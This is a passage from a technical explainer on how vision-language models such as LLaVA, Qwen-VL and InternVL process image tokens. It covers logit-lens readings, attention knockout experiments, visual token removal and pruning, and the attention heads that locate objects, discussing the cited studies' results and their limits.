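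How many visual tokens can be interpreted as words also depends on the task the model learned. When Krojer and colleagues trained a projector to answer questions about an object's position with only "top" or "bottom", the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, or by 30 when they also trained the backbone. The few remaining interpretable words were generic, such as "upper" and "background". A visual token could carry what such a task requires without resembling the name of anything in the picture.

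A simpler reason the two lenses can disagree is that the logit lens uses the language model's output head, which scores possible next words. In an image of printed text, LatentLens labeled one patch "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", which is a sensible word to follow "couch" but doesn't describe the patch.

### Function words on top

In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (May 2026), Saini, Tang and colleagues applied the logit lens to image patches at layers 26 to 28, where Neo and colleagues had found the best readings in LLaVA. Many patches decoded to punctuation or to words such as "a", "in" and "by". Next-word prediction may also help to explain this odd result.

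Saini and colleagues attribute this to a component that visual tokens share with text in general. To find it, they collected the vectors of words in training captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which those vectors vary most. The top few were nearly the same whichever caption dataset they used, so they probably reflect language as such and not the content of particular captions. They then removed the top k directions from each visual token v:

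v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

Here m is the average text vector, kᵢ is the i-th direction, and the sum runs over the k directions removed. In the toy example above, this is like deleting the second number of the layer-2 vector (0.5, 1.5). "_status" then scores 0, and "plate" scores highest even though the first number hasn't changed.

After the removal, the decoded word changed from "a" to "doorway" for one patch, from "in" to "man" for another, and from "by" to "refrigerator" for a third. These examples come from a figure with 11 patches in four images, which shows that function words can hide a description but not how often this happens.

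Saini and colleagues found broader evidence by training linear classifiers to detect 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens. Removing the text directions from the tokens improved the classifiers' scores at every depth. Removing directions cannot add information to a vector, so the information about the objects must already have been there, in a form that was harder for a linear classifier to use.

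They interpret the text directions as a bias that obscures visual detail and makes models describe things that aren't there. Removing the directions reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 52.8% to 45.6%, although the model also named slightly fewer of the objects that were present (75.1%, down from 77.9%). For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share fell from 35.2% to 29.8% with no such loss. These directions therefore affect answers, but the function words in the lens could appear simply because "a" and "in" are likely next words almost anywhere in English text. The two explanations are compatible, and the 11 patches can't distinguish between them.

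### LLaVA and Chameleon

All the models so far start from a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model. Chameleon instead learned from text and discrete image codes together, and its results differ. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested it alongside LLaVA in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a language model represents inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether they are English, Chinese, code or images, and that these shared representations can be interpreted using words from the model's main training language.

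The simplest test used images that were entirely red, green, blue or black. In LLaVA's intermediate layers, the correct colour word ranked first in the whole vocabulary for up to just over 20% of patches. That is far above chance, but low for an image that contains nothing else. The prompt put the question "What is the color in the image?" before the image, so the patches could attend to it, which may have raised the ranking of colour words.

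For ordinary photographs, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 images in which annotators had outlined and labelled every region. For patches that lay mostly within one region, they compared the lens probability of the region's label with that of a random label. In LLaVA, the correct label was clearly more probable, and random labels had a probability close to zero. In Chameleon, the correct label was more probable at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a looser test, both models' patches gave more probability to nouns from the image's own caption than to nouns from an unrelated one. The lens can therefore recover some words related to the scene from Chameleon's patches, but its probabilities barely indicate what each patch shows.

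Wu and colleagues found evidence that word directions play a part in how Chameleon processes images. They showed the model an image with two colours and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced the vectors of all patches of one colour with the output vector for a new colour word minus the output vector for the old one. They then asked which two colours were in the image. An attempt counted as a success only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one, so it would fail if the new word had spread to the whole answer. At the best layers, more than 80% of attempts succeeded.

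Chameleon can therefore use a colour word placed at an image position, even though the lens finds few such words there naturally. A weak lens reading doesn't prove that a model lacks the information or couldn't use it in that form. But the replacement vectors were artificial and contained only the difference between two colour words, so they don't show that Chameleon's own patches convey colour this way. The test also covered only 48 combinations of four colours, because the model did not reliably recognise others.

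### Training a model to give better readings

Training can also change the lens reading directly. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an extra penalty on the visual tokens at the last layer. For a picture of a cat, the penalty is −log p("cat") averaged over the patches inside the cat's box, plus −log(1 − p("cat")) averaged over the patches outside it, so it is smallest when "cat" is likely inside the box and unlikely outside it.

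They then used the lens probabilities as a map to outline the object that a phrase described, and measured how much the outline overlapped with the true one. On the RefCOCO benchmark, LLaVA scored 59.4% before fine-tuning, 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.8% with the penalty. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 63.2%, 65.1% and 71.2%. In a separate comparison, the penalty roughly tripled the ratio of an object's average lens score inside its box to its average over the whole image.

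The penalty also made LLaVA better at locating objects. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki asked it for the coordinates of an object's centre, the median error was 9.2 pixels with the penalty and 13.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on VQAv2, a general question-answering benchmark, barely changed, rising from 78.9% to 79.0% for LLaVA and from 80.6% to 80.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. Two versions of a model can therefore answer ordinary questions almost equally well even when one has a much sharper lens map.

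## How image information reaches the question and the answer

A visual token may encode a lamp's red colour at every layer, but the colour can affect the answer only if attention carries it to a text position. Researchers use attention knockout to find the layers where this happens.

### Blocking attention layer by layer

Knockout extends the causal mask to stop the receiving positions, such as the words of the question, from attending to the source positions, such as the visual tokens. The researcher sets the attention scores between them to −∞ in every head of the chosen layers, then measures how much worse the answer gets.

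Suppose that in one head the word "light" has an attention score of 2 for a lamp patch, 1 for a road patch and 1 for itself. The softmax gives weights of 58%, 21% and 21%. Blocking attention to the lamp sets its score to −∞, and the weights become 0%, 50% and 50%. The word now gets nothing from the lamp at this layer and more than twice as much from the road and from itself. Blocking hundreds of tokens at once can therefore disturb a model in ways that have little to do with the missing information.

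The lamp's colour may also reach the word at a different layer, so researchers usually block several neighbouring layers together and slide this window through the model. The width of the window can change the result. For example, suppose the question tokens in a 12-layer model take in the general scene at layer 2 and again at layer 3. Either copy is enough, but losing both lowers accuracy by 40 points. The question tokens take in the lamp's colour only at layer 8, and losing it lowers accuracy by 20 points.

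| Window width | Loss of accuracy, by the layer at the window's centre |
|---|---|
| 1 layer | 20 points at layer 8, none elsewhere |
| 3 layers | 40 points at layers 2–3, 20 points at layers 7–9 |
| 9 layers | 40 points at layers 1–3, 60 points at layers 4–6, 20 points at layers 7–12 |

The one-layer window does not detect the scene at all, because the second copy makes up for the first. The nine-layer window gives one long drop that is deepest at layers 4–6, where the model transfers nothing. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) saw the same effect in a real model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, where two separate drops gradually merged into one as they widened the window from 1 to 15 layers.

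Another design blocks attention in every layer from a given one onward, which shows by what depth the transfer is complete. Some studies report accuracy, and others report the relative change in the answer's probability. A fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.32 is a 60% drop, but the answer may still rank first.

### Describing a photograph

*What's in the Image?* tested InternVL2-76B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on 80 photographs with the instruction "describe the image". GPT-4 listed the objects in each model's normal description and in its description under knockout. The study then compared the two lists using an F1 score, which is 1 if the lists match and 0 if they have nothing in common. GPT-4 matches objects a little inconsistently, so even a harmless knockout scored only about 0.8.

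Researchers blocked attention to the image from the words the model generates, from the instruction, and from both at once. When InternVL2's generated words had no access to the image at any layer, the F1 score was 0.4. The model still described a black cat in a white sink, but it left out the tap and the toothpaste. It also described a Marine's white cap as black. When the instruction had no access to the image, the score was 0, and the model replied that it could not describe images. LLaVA-1.5 behaved the same way.

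The researchers conclude that the instruction's tokens store a compressed description of the whole image. The score of 0.4 is good evidence for this, since "describe the image" contains nothing about cats or sinks. The score of 0 is harder to interpret, because this knockout also cuts off the image from the last position of the prompt, which produces the first word of the reply. A model that starts with "I'm sorry" will probably go on to refuse, even if its later words could attend to every patch.

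A further experiment tested what kind of image information the instruction's tokens hold. The researchers ran InternVL2 on each image with the instruction "describe the image", discarded the visual tokens, and had the model answer new yes/no questions from the MME benchmark using only the stored instruction tokens. Accuracy was 74% on questions about the type of scene but 47% on both counting and colour, where guessing gives 50%. Adding back the 5% of visual tokens with the most attention raised the average over ten kinds of question from 61% to 81%, close to the full model's 85%. The instruction tokens therefore seem to hold the gist of an image, while details such as number and colour stay in the visual tokens.

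To find which layers matter, the researchers let InternVL2 attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40 of its 80. The F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.81 in all three configurations, about as high as it can go, so a quarter of the layers was enough. In LLaVA-1.5, the important range was layers 4 to 20 of 32, or half the model. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to LLaVA's smaller size, but the two models also process images differently.

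Another analysis covered 231 objects that InternVL2 had named normally but missed when its generated words could not attend to the image. In the middle layers, the attention from an object's word peaked on the object, or within one token of it, in nearly 73% of cases. Attention maps alone are weak evidence, but these agree with the knockout result that the model needs direct access to the image for these details.

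### Two transfers into the question

When a model writes a long description, it can draw on the image again at every word. Zhang and colleagues instead studied questions answered in a word or phrase, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" They used 5,525 questions of six types and tested each model only on those it answered correctly. Their main results use the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B and windows of nine layers.

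Blocking the question's attention to the image lowered the probability of the right answer in two ranges of layers. With windows centred on layers 0 to 4, the probability fell by about 60% on average. With windows centred near layer 10, it fell by about 21% for four of the question types and by less for the two that involve comparison or logic.

Zhang and colleagues then divided the visual tokens into those that cover the objects mentioned in the question and those that don't. The tokens outside the objects accounted for most of the first fall, and the object tokens for most of the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first copies general information about the whole image into the question, then adds information from the regions the question is about.

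The second step is better supported than the first. If an object is small, "the rest" includes most of the 576 visual tokens, and blocking so many at once could do harm for the reason given above. The number of tokens blocked can't explain why the objects' tokens matter more near layer 10. Zhang and colleagues also found that the transfer near layer 10 depends on which answer is correct. In a question such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", much more image information went to the correct option than to the wrong one. If only a general summary of the image were transferred, both options should receive similar amounts.

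The information then moves from the question to the last position of the prompt. Blocking this position's attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%. Blocking its attention to the image had almost no effect for five of the six question types. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position and found that the probability of the correct word rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the model. The word was lowercase at first, and the capitalised form became more probable only after layer 20. This suggests that the model computes the answer by about halfway through and that later layers adjust its capitalisation.

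Three other LLaVA models gave similar results, though the first fall was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B had only one fall. Dividing the visual tokens in that last model still showed that the rest of the image mattered before the objects did. All four models use the same CLIP encoder and similar training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that other model families behave the same way.

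### A direct route from the object to the answer

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the last position received almost no information directly from the image, but Neo and colleagues found that it did receive some. They asked LLaVA-1.5 their 100 open questions, such as "What is on the bed?", started its reply with "It is a", and blocked attention from "a" to parts of the image. The table gives the share of correct answers that remained.

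| Layers blocked | Object and adjacent tokens | All other visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% | 88% |
| 5–14 | 99% | 100% |
| 11–20 | 90% | 97% |
| 15–24 | 82% | 96% |
| 21–31 | 89% | 98% |
| All | 67% | 82% |

The object's tokens mattered most in layers 15 to 24, and the rest of the image mattered mainly in the first ten. Zhang and colleagues found the same order, with general content first and the object later, but here the information goes straight to the position that produces the answer. LLaVA-Phi-3, which has a different language backbone, showed the same late dependence on the object.

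The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Zhang and colleagues' questions name the relevant object or list the possible answers, so the model can attach image information to those words. "What is on the bed?" doesn't name the object on the bed. Zhang and colleagues found a slight direct effect for only one type of question, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" That type also doesn't list possible answers, but another type without them showed no such effect.

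When Neo and colleagues replaced the object tokens and adjacent tokens at the input of the backbone, 87% of the answers became wrong. Blocking the last position's attention to the same tokens in all layers made only 33% wrong. Even in this experiment, then, enough information about the object must have reached the answer through other positions in most cases.

Those positions could be in the question or elsewhere in the image. Neo and colleagues did not block the question's attention to the image, so their results don't show which. They did test an earlier proposal that the model summarizes the image in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking that row's attention to the rest of the image changed none of the answers.

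### Changing the wording of the question

Knockout shows which connections matter, but not what the model does with the information. To study this, Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each layer to predict a dog's breed from the vector at the last position of the prompt. The prompt was always "Does this image show an animal?" with an instruction to answer yes or no. Because the text is the same for every breed, a probe that succeeds must be using information from the image.

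They then tested the same probes on new photographs with three kinds of altered prompt. The first replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show". The second asked about a plane instead of an animal, so the right answer became "no". The third kept the question but asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. If a probe still works after one of these changes, the vector at that layer has not changed much in the directions the probe uses.

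In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing a word with a near-synonym made little difference in layers 1 to 4. It lowered accuracy most in the middle layers, by about 40% at layer 13 when "feature" replaced "show", and accuracy recovered in the later layers. With the plane question, accuracy stayed low through the last layer. With 1 or 0 as the answers, it rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee interpret these results as four stages, which they also find at different depths in Qwen2-VL-7B.

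| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining image and wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Reasoning about the question | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Preparing the form of the answer | 16–32 | 21–28 |

"Visual grounding" here means only that some information about the breed has reached the last position. It doesn't imply that the model has selected the dog's region or will use the breed information. The data don't fully support the other labels either. A probe may fail after a change of wording only because the breed information now lies in a different direction of the vector. Training new probes on the altered prompts would show whether the information was still there. The safest conclusion is that, in the last two stages of LLaVA-1.5, the vectors depend on the answer's meaning before its form. Zhang and colleagues saw the same order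 when the capital letter appeared late.

Yu and Lee attribute the difference between the two models to the language backbone's architecture. Their third model, a LLaVA-NeXT version built on Llama 3, partly supports this. Its stages fell at depths similar to those in LLaVA-1.5, even though it has up to four times as many visual tokens and a backbone with different pretraining. But Qwen2-VL differs from the LLaVA models in its vision encoder and image training as well as its backbone, and one model isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

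### Removing the visual tokens halfway

If the text positions already hold the image information they need by some layer, the model should work without visual tokens from then on. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* by deleting all visual tokens at a chosen layer. For the text positions, this has the same effect as blocking their attention to the image from that layer onward, but it also saves computation.

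LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1,866 on MME normally and 1,872 with the visual tokens deleted at layer 16 of 32. It scored 971 with no image, and 845 with a blank white image whose tokens were deleted at the same layer.

The score of 971 is no better than random guessing. Each of MME's 14 subtasks gives up to 100 points for the percentage of correct answers and up to 100 for the percentage of images with both questions right, so guessing would earn about 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask, or 1,050 in total. Lin and colleagues take the score to mean that the model can answer some of the questions from the text alone, but the scoring rules suggest otherwise. This makes the withdrawal result more convincing, because nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing depends on the image, yet the model keeps that advantage without visual tokens after layer 16.

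Lin and colleagues found much the same in other models.

| Model | Layer of removal | MME, all layers | MME, tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16 of 32 | 1,866 | 1,872 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20 of 40 | 1,827 | 1,829 |
| InternVL2-4B | 16 of 32 | 2,073 | 2,081 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 18 of 28 | 1,881 | 1,888 |

Qwen2-VL-2B did drop from 71.9 to 70.0 on another benchmark, MMBench. Zhang and colleagues also deleted the image tokens from the last 20 of 40 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B, with no loss of accuracy on six datasets.

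Removing the visual tokens too early hurts performance. When Lin and colleagues picked the removal layer at random between 8 and 24, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, fell from 85.8 to 76.1. Their method instead runs the model on 20 examples from the task and picks the first layer at which removal barely changes the output. They expect harder tasks to need the visual tokens through more layers.

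They conclude that visual tokens are unnecessary in the deep layers. This seems to conflict with Neo and colleagues' finding that blocking the object's tokens in layers 21 to 31 of the same model eliminated 11% of the correct answers, but the tasks again differ. POPE and MME questions include what to check, so the model only has to carry forward a yes or no. Naming an object that the question doesn't mention requires more information, and the model apparently still draws on the image for this past the halfway point of its layers. Their conclusion therefore holds for many benchmarks but not for every question.

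### Pruning and the loss of location

Pruning methods delete some of the visual tokens, often before they reach the backbone. *Nüwa* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how these methods affect question answering and localisation, where the model draws a box around the object a phrase describes. In its tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 576 visual tokens to an average of 64 per layer. With VisionZip, a leading method that works on the vision encoder's output, the model kept 94% of its performance on question answering but only 7% on localisation. Its score on the RefCOCO test set fell from 58.3 to 4.0. Averaging neighbouring patches gave 12.0, the best result among the existing methods tested.

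Much of the loss comes from the tokens' position numbers, which give the backbone each token's place in the sequence. VisionZip numbers the tokens it keeps consecutively, so patches from distant parts of the image can get adjacent numbers. Huang and colleagues instead spread the numbers over the original range, keeping the relative distances between tokens. With 128 tokens, this raised VisionZip's RefCOCO score from 4.5 to 21.4, while its scores on three question-answering benchmarks changed by less than two points. The result agrees with Schaumlöffel and colleagues' shuffling experiment, in which LLaVA could still name objects but could no longer locate them.

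Huang and colleagues' own method, Nüwa, divides the image into a grid and keeps tokens from every cell. With an average of 64 tokens, it preserved 95% of question-answering performance and 47% of localisation performance. The grid accounts for most of the localisation gain. At 128 tokens, the RefCOCO score was 6.4 without the grid and 45.1 with it, while accuracy on the question-answering benchmark GQA rose only from 59.6% to 60.2%.

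With a quarter of its visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 97% of its question-answering performance and 84% of its localisation performance. LLaVA-1.5 kept only 79% of its localisation performance, even with a third of its visual tokens.

These experiments are consistent with the results on late removal, because VisionZip and the first step of Nüwa discard tokens before the backbone has processed them. But they limit what late removal can prove. The six still-image benchmarks in Lin and colleagues' main comparison test question answering, and a model can do well on them with little information about where objects are. Lin and colleagues also tried late removal on LISA, a model that outlines objects, and its scores did not change. But LISA has a separate image encoder to draw the outlines, so its backbone doesn't have to supply exact coordinates.

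Nüwa also removes visual tokens a second time, in the middle of the backbone, leaving 16 in the 64-token setting. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much of the remaining localisation loss comes from this second cut. When they weighted attention by its estimated effect on the output, they found that localisation relies more on visual tokens in the middle layers than question answering does. A layer at which LLaVA can safely drop the image for yes/no questions may therefore be too early to drop it when the model has to draw a box.

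### Which order holds in which models

The knockouts most firmly support a staged account of how models in the LLaVA family answer short-answer questions. General image information reaches the question tokens in the early layers, information from the relevant objects follows, and the last position collects the result around the middle of the model. The size of the first transfer varies between LLaVA versions. If the question contains no word to attach the object to, part of the object's information goes directly to the last position instead, in later layers. For long descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2-76B also draw on the image again in their middle layers for details that the prompt's tokens do not hold.

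The evidence from Qwen models is less consistent. Yu and Lee's probes suggest that Qwen2-VL-7B begins combining the image with the wording at layer 2. *FlowMM* (2025) found that in the shallow layers of the closely related Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens attend mostly to image tokens and text tokens to text tokens. Attention between the two increases only deeper in the model. This pattern fits poorly with an early transfer of general content like the one in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

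*FlowMM* averages attention over all heads, which could hide a few heads that carry a lot of image information in early layers. Low attention also does not prove that a connection is unimportant. Lin and colleagues' removal test on Qwen2-VL-2B is causal, but it shows only that most of the information the benchmarks require has reached the text by layer 18 of 28. It could still arrive in a different order than in LLaVA.

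## The attention heads that find the region

Attention knockout usually blocks every head in a layer at once, so it can show where image information reaches the text but not which heads carry it. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer, and most attend only weakly to the image. Several teams have searched for the few that attend to the region a phrase or question refers to.

### Localisation heads

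Averaging LLaVA-1.5-7B's text-to-image attention over all layers and heads gives a sparse, noisy map. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a few individual heads give far better maps, which consistently fall on the object the text describes. They call these localisation heads and identified them using 1,000 pictures and phrases from RefCOCO.

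For each image, they measure each head's attention from the last token of the phrase, which can draw on all the words before it. They keep a head only if enough of this attention goes to the image. The threshold is 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and most heads fall below it.

They then measure how compact the map is. They mark every patch with above-average attention, group touching patches into clusters, and compute the spatial entropy:

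H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

P(Cᵢ) is cluster i's share of the marked patches. Suppose a head marks 12 patches. Using natural logarithms, H is 0 if they form one cluster, about 0.45 if they form clusters of ten and two, and about 1.39 if they form four clusters of three. For each picture, Kang and colleagues list the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy, then rank heads by how often they appear on these lists. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top two heads are both in layer 14.

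This procedure never uses the object's true location, so a head could rank high by attending to some other compact region. Kang and colleagues therefore compared the maps with the objects' true outlines. The maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the objects, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

The method smooths and adds up the attention maps of the top three heads, then draws a box around the area with the most attention. The table gives the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 on three validation sets. GroundVLP is the best earlier method that needs no extra training, and Shikra is a VLM fine-tuned to output coordinates.

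| Method | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, three heads | 73.2% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | 86.5% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | 87.2% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| GroundVLP | 65.0% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Shikra-7B | 87.0% | 81.6% | 82.3% |

Three heads of an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 thus locate objects about as well as a model trained to do so. The smallest models do less well, and DeepSeek-VL-1.3B scores below GroundVLP on two of the three datasets. Using more than three heads doesn't help. On the related task of outlining the object, the average score over ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five.

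Both criteria are necessary. When heads were chosen by attention to the image alone, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on RefCOCO fell from 87.2% to 23.9%, and when they were chosen by entropy alone, it fell to 31.3%. Choosing the best heads separately for each picture gave 67.4%, presumably because a head can have a compact map on the wrong object in one picture but rarely does so consistently across a thousand.

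*Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) also traces grounding to a small number of heads, across several model architectures and sizes, though it relies on example maps. *Few Contrastive Attention Heads Enable Visual Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sengar, Saurez and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that grounding depends on a few "contrastive" heads.

### Patches that attract attention whatever the question

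Part of the noise in the average map comes from attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention whichever word the model is processing. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found such sinks among the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one picture, the same irrelevant patches stood out for "knife" and for "cup". Text-only models also have attention sinks, including the token that marks the beginning of the text and some punctuation marks.

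A sink token's vector has extreme values in a few fixed dimensions, which are the same for visual sinks and the beginning-of-text token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are dimensions 1,415 and 2,533 of 4,096. Kang and colleagues divide the larger absolute value in these two dimensions by the root mean square of the whole vector, and call the token a sink if the result is at least 20. At that threshold, one dimension accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length (20² / 4,096).

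When Kang and colleagues blocked the text's attention to the visual sinks, performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens reduced it much more. Strong attention has little effect when the value vector is short. For example, a weight of 0.40 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.04, while a weight of 0.10 on one of length 2 contributes 0.20. They measured these contributions and found them much smaller for sinks than for other visual tokens.

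Most visual sinks lie in the background, so the brightest spot on a raw attention map can be a piece of wall that hardly affects the answer. Sinks could also interfere with the search for localisation heads. A head that puts half its attention on one sink patch passes the test of attention to the image, and it has a spatial entropy of 0 if only that patch is above average. The accurate boxes suggest that the top three heads don't do this, but some lower-ranked heads probably do. Gandikota and Bau (2026) note in *Gaze Heads* that the released code for localisation heads also discards any head whose attention concentrates on the bottom row of the image.

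Sinks can also help identify useful heads. Kang and colleagues selected heads that attend to the image but mostly avoid its sinks. In those heads, they moved 60% of the attention on all sinks, including text tokens, to the non-sink visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did this without selecting heads, the model could no longer produce answers.

### Scoring heads by the object they attend to

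A good attention map doesn't show that the model needs the head that produced it. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that models do need. In text-only models, fewer than 5% of heads are mainly responsible for retrieving a fact from a long document, and Park and colleagues searched for visual retrieval heads that do the same with images.

They gave each model a phrase and asked it to write the coordinates of a box around the object. On one example, the score of head h in layer l is

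Θ(l, h) = (1 / |Q|) Σₜ Σⱼ α(t, j)

Here α(t, j) is the head's attention from token t to visual token j. The sum over t covers the |Q| tokens the model generates, and the sum over j covers the visual tokens that overlap the true box. The final score is the average over 200 examples.

Suppose the model writes two tokens and the object covers patches B and C. One head might have these attention weights:

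| Token written | Patch A | Patch B (object) | Patch C (object) | Patch D | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.977 |
| Second | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.985 |

The first token gives the object 0.012 + 0.008 = 0.020 of its attention and the second gives it 0.010, so the score is 0.015. This is high for a real model. In the four models that Park and colleagues studied most closely, more than 85% of heads scored no higher than 0.001, and at most 4% scored above 0.005. A sink in the background adds nothing to the score because it lies outside the box.

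### Switching the heads off

Park and colleagues then tested whether the top 20 heads matter by setting their output to zero. Twenty heads are 2.6% of the 784 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.7% of the 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows accuracy on RefCOCO. They tested the first four models on 8,611 examples that they had not used to choose the heads, and the other seven on 500.

| Model | All heads on | 20 random heads off | 20 retrieval heads off |
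|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.0% |
| Magma-8B | 68.8% | 64.0% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8% | 77.8% | 5.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 93.0% | 91.6% | 21.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.0% | 86.8% | 11.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 86.4% | 85.8% | 10.0% |
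| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | 74.2% | 73.8% | 18.0% |

Park and colleagues put the loss at up to 80 percentage points, but InternVL3-8B lost 85. Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision, the least affected model, lost 56.

The heads seem to be partly redundant. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off the top head lowered accuracy by about one point, and switching off the top five lowered it by seven, but with ten off, accuracy fell to 10%. An experiment that removes one head at a time would miss most of this effect.

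Switching off the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B greatly increased the number of correctly formatted boxes in the wrong place, but outputs that could not be read as a box remained rare. Park and colleagues compare this to text-only models that lose their retrieval heads and still write fluently but get the facts wrong.

The same heads matter when the answer contains no coordinates. Park and colleagues took the top 20 heads from RefCOCO and switched them off on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the range over the first four models above, in percentage points.

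| Benchmark | Subject | Fall with retrieval heads off | Change with random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAW | Attributes such as colour | 18 to 26 | −1 to 0 |
| Spatial457 | Properties of a single object | 27 to 41 | −2 to −1 |
| SpatialRGPT | Size of objects | 9 to 28 | −5 to +3 |
| CV-Bench | Counting, depth and spatial relations | 12 to 22 | −3 to +3 |
| MMStar | Questions that need the image | 10 to 20 | −2 to 0 |
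| CountBenchQA | Counting | 13 to 22 | 0 to +1 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 10 to 24 | 0 to +3 |

Performance fell in all 28 cases, but by less than it did for boxes, partly because a model that can't find the object may still guess the right option.

Random heads are a fairly weak control because most heads attend little to the image. A stricter control would be heads in the same layers that attend strongly to the image but not to the object. Park and colleagues come closest to this by switching off the heads that earlier methods select, including localisation heads. In the four models tested, this reduced performance less than switching off the same number of visual retrieval heads.

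### Reading attention from the answer or from the prompt

Kang and colleagues measured a head's attention from the end of the prompt, while Park and colleagues measured it from the tokens the model generates. Park and colleagues compared both choices, keeping the rest of their scoring method the same. Each cell below gives two RefCOCO accuracies, the first with heads scored from output tokens switched off and the second with heads scored from prompt tokens switched off. Lower accuracy means the heads that were switched off mattered more.

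| Heads off | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% / 56% | 84% / 80% | 51% / 72% | 84% / 87% |
| 10 | 10% / 11% | 33% / 80% | 12% / 39% | 64% / 72% |
| 20 | 7% / 8% | 20% / 51% | 9% / 16% | 32% / 46% |
| 50 | 7% / 10% | 9% / 7% | 8% / 14% | 17% / 10% |

Output tokens gave the better selection in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including all eight with 10 or 20 heads. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model needing the location most when it is writing the answer. While the model reads the phrase, a head may attend to the object for other reasons, such as interpreting the phrase. The test also somewhat favours output tokens, because it measures how well the model writes coordinates.

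The other choices in their formula matter more for some models than Park and colleagues say. One alternative score counts only how often the object contains the most-attended token, ignoring how much attention the object gets. With 20 heads chosen using this score turned off, InternVL3.5-8B had an accuracy of 64%, compared with 32% for heads chosen using the standard score. This difference is larger than the one between output and prompt tokens.

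All 20 heads lie in the middle of each model:

| Model | Layers of the top 20 heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14–19 of 28 | 0.50–0.68 |
| InternVL3-8B | 14–20 of 28 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–23 of 36 | 0.47–0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17–24 of 36 | 0.47–0.67 |

The heads are unevenly spread within these ranges. Thirteen of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 20 are in layers 16 and 19, and none are in layer 15. The selection is also stable. Selecting with five to ten examples gives nearly the same heads as selecting with 200, and 15 of the 20 also rank in the top 20 on RefSpatialBench, a much harder set of phrases about spatial relations.

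### Removing, enlarging and shuffling an object

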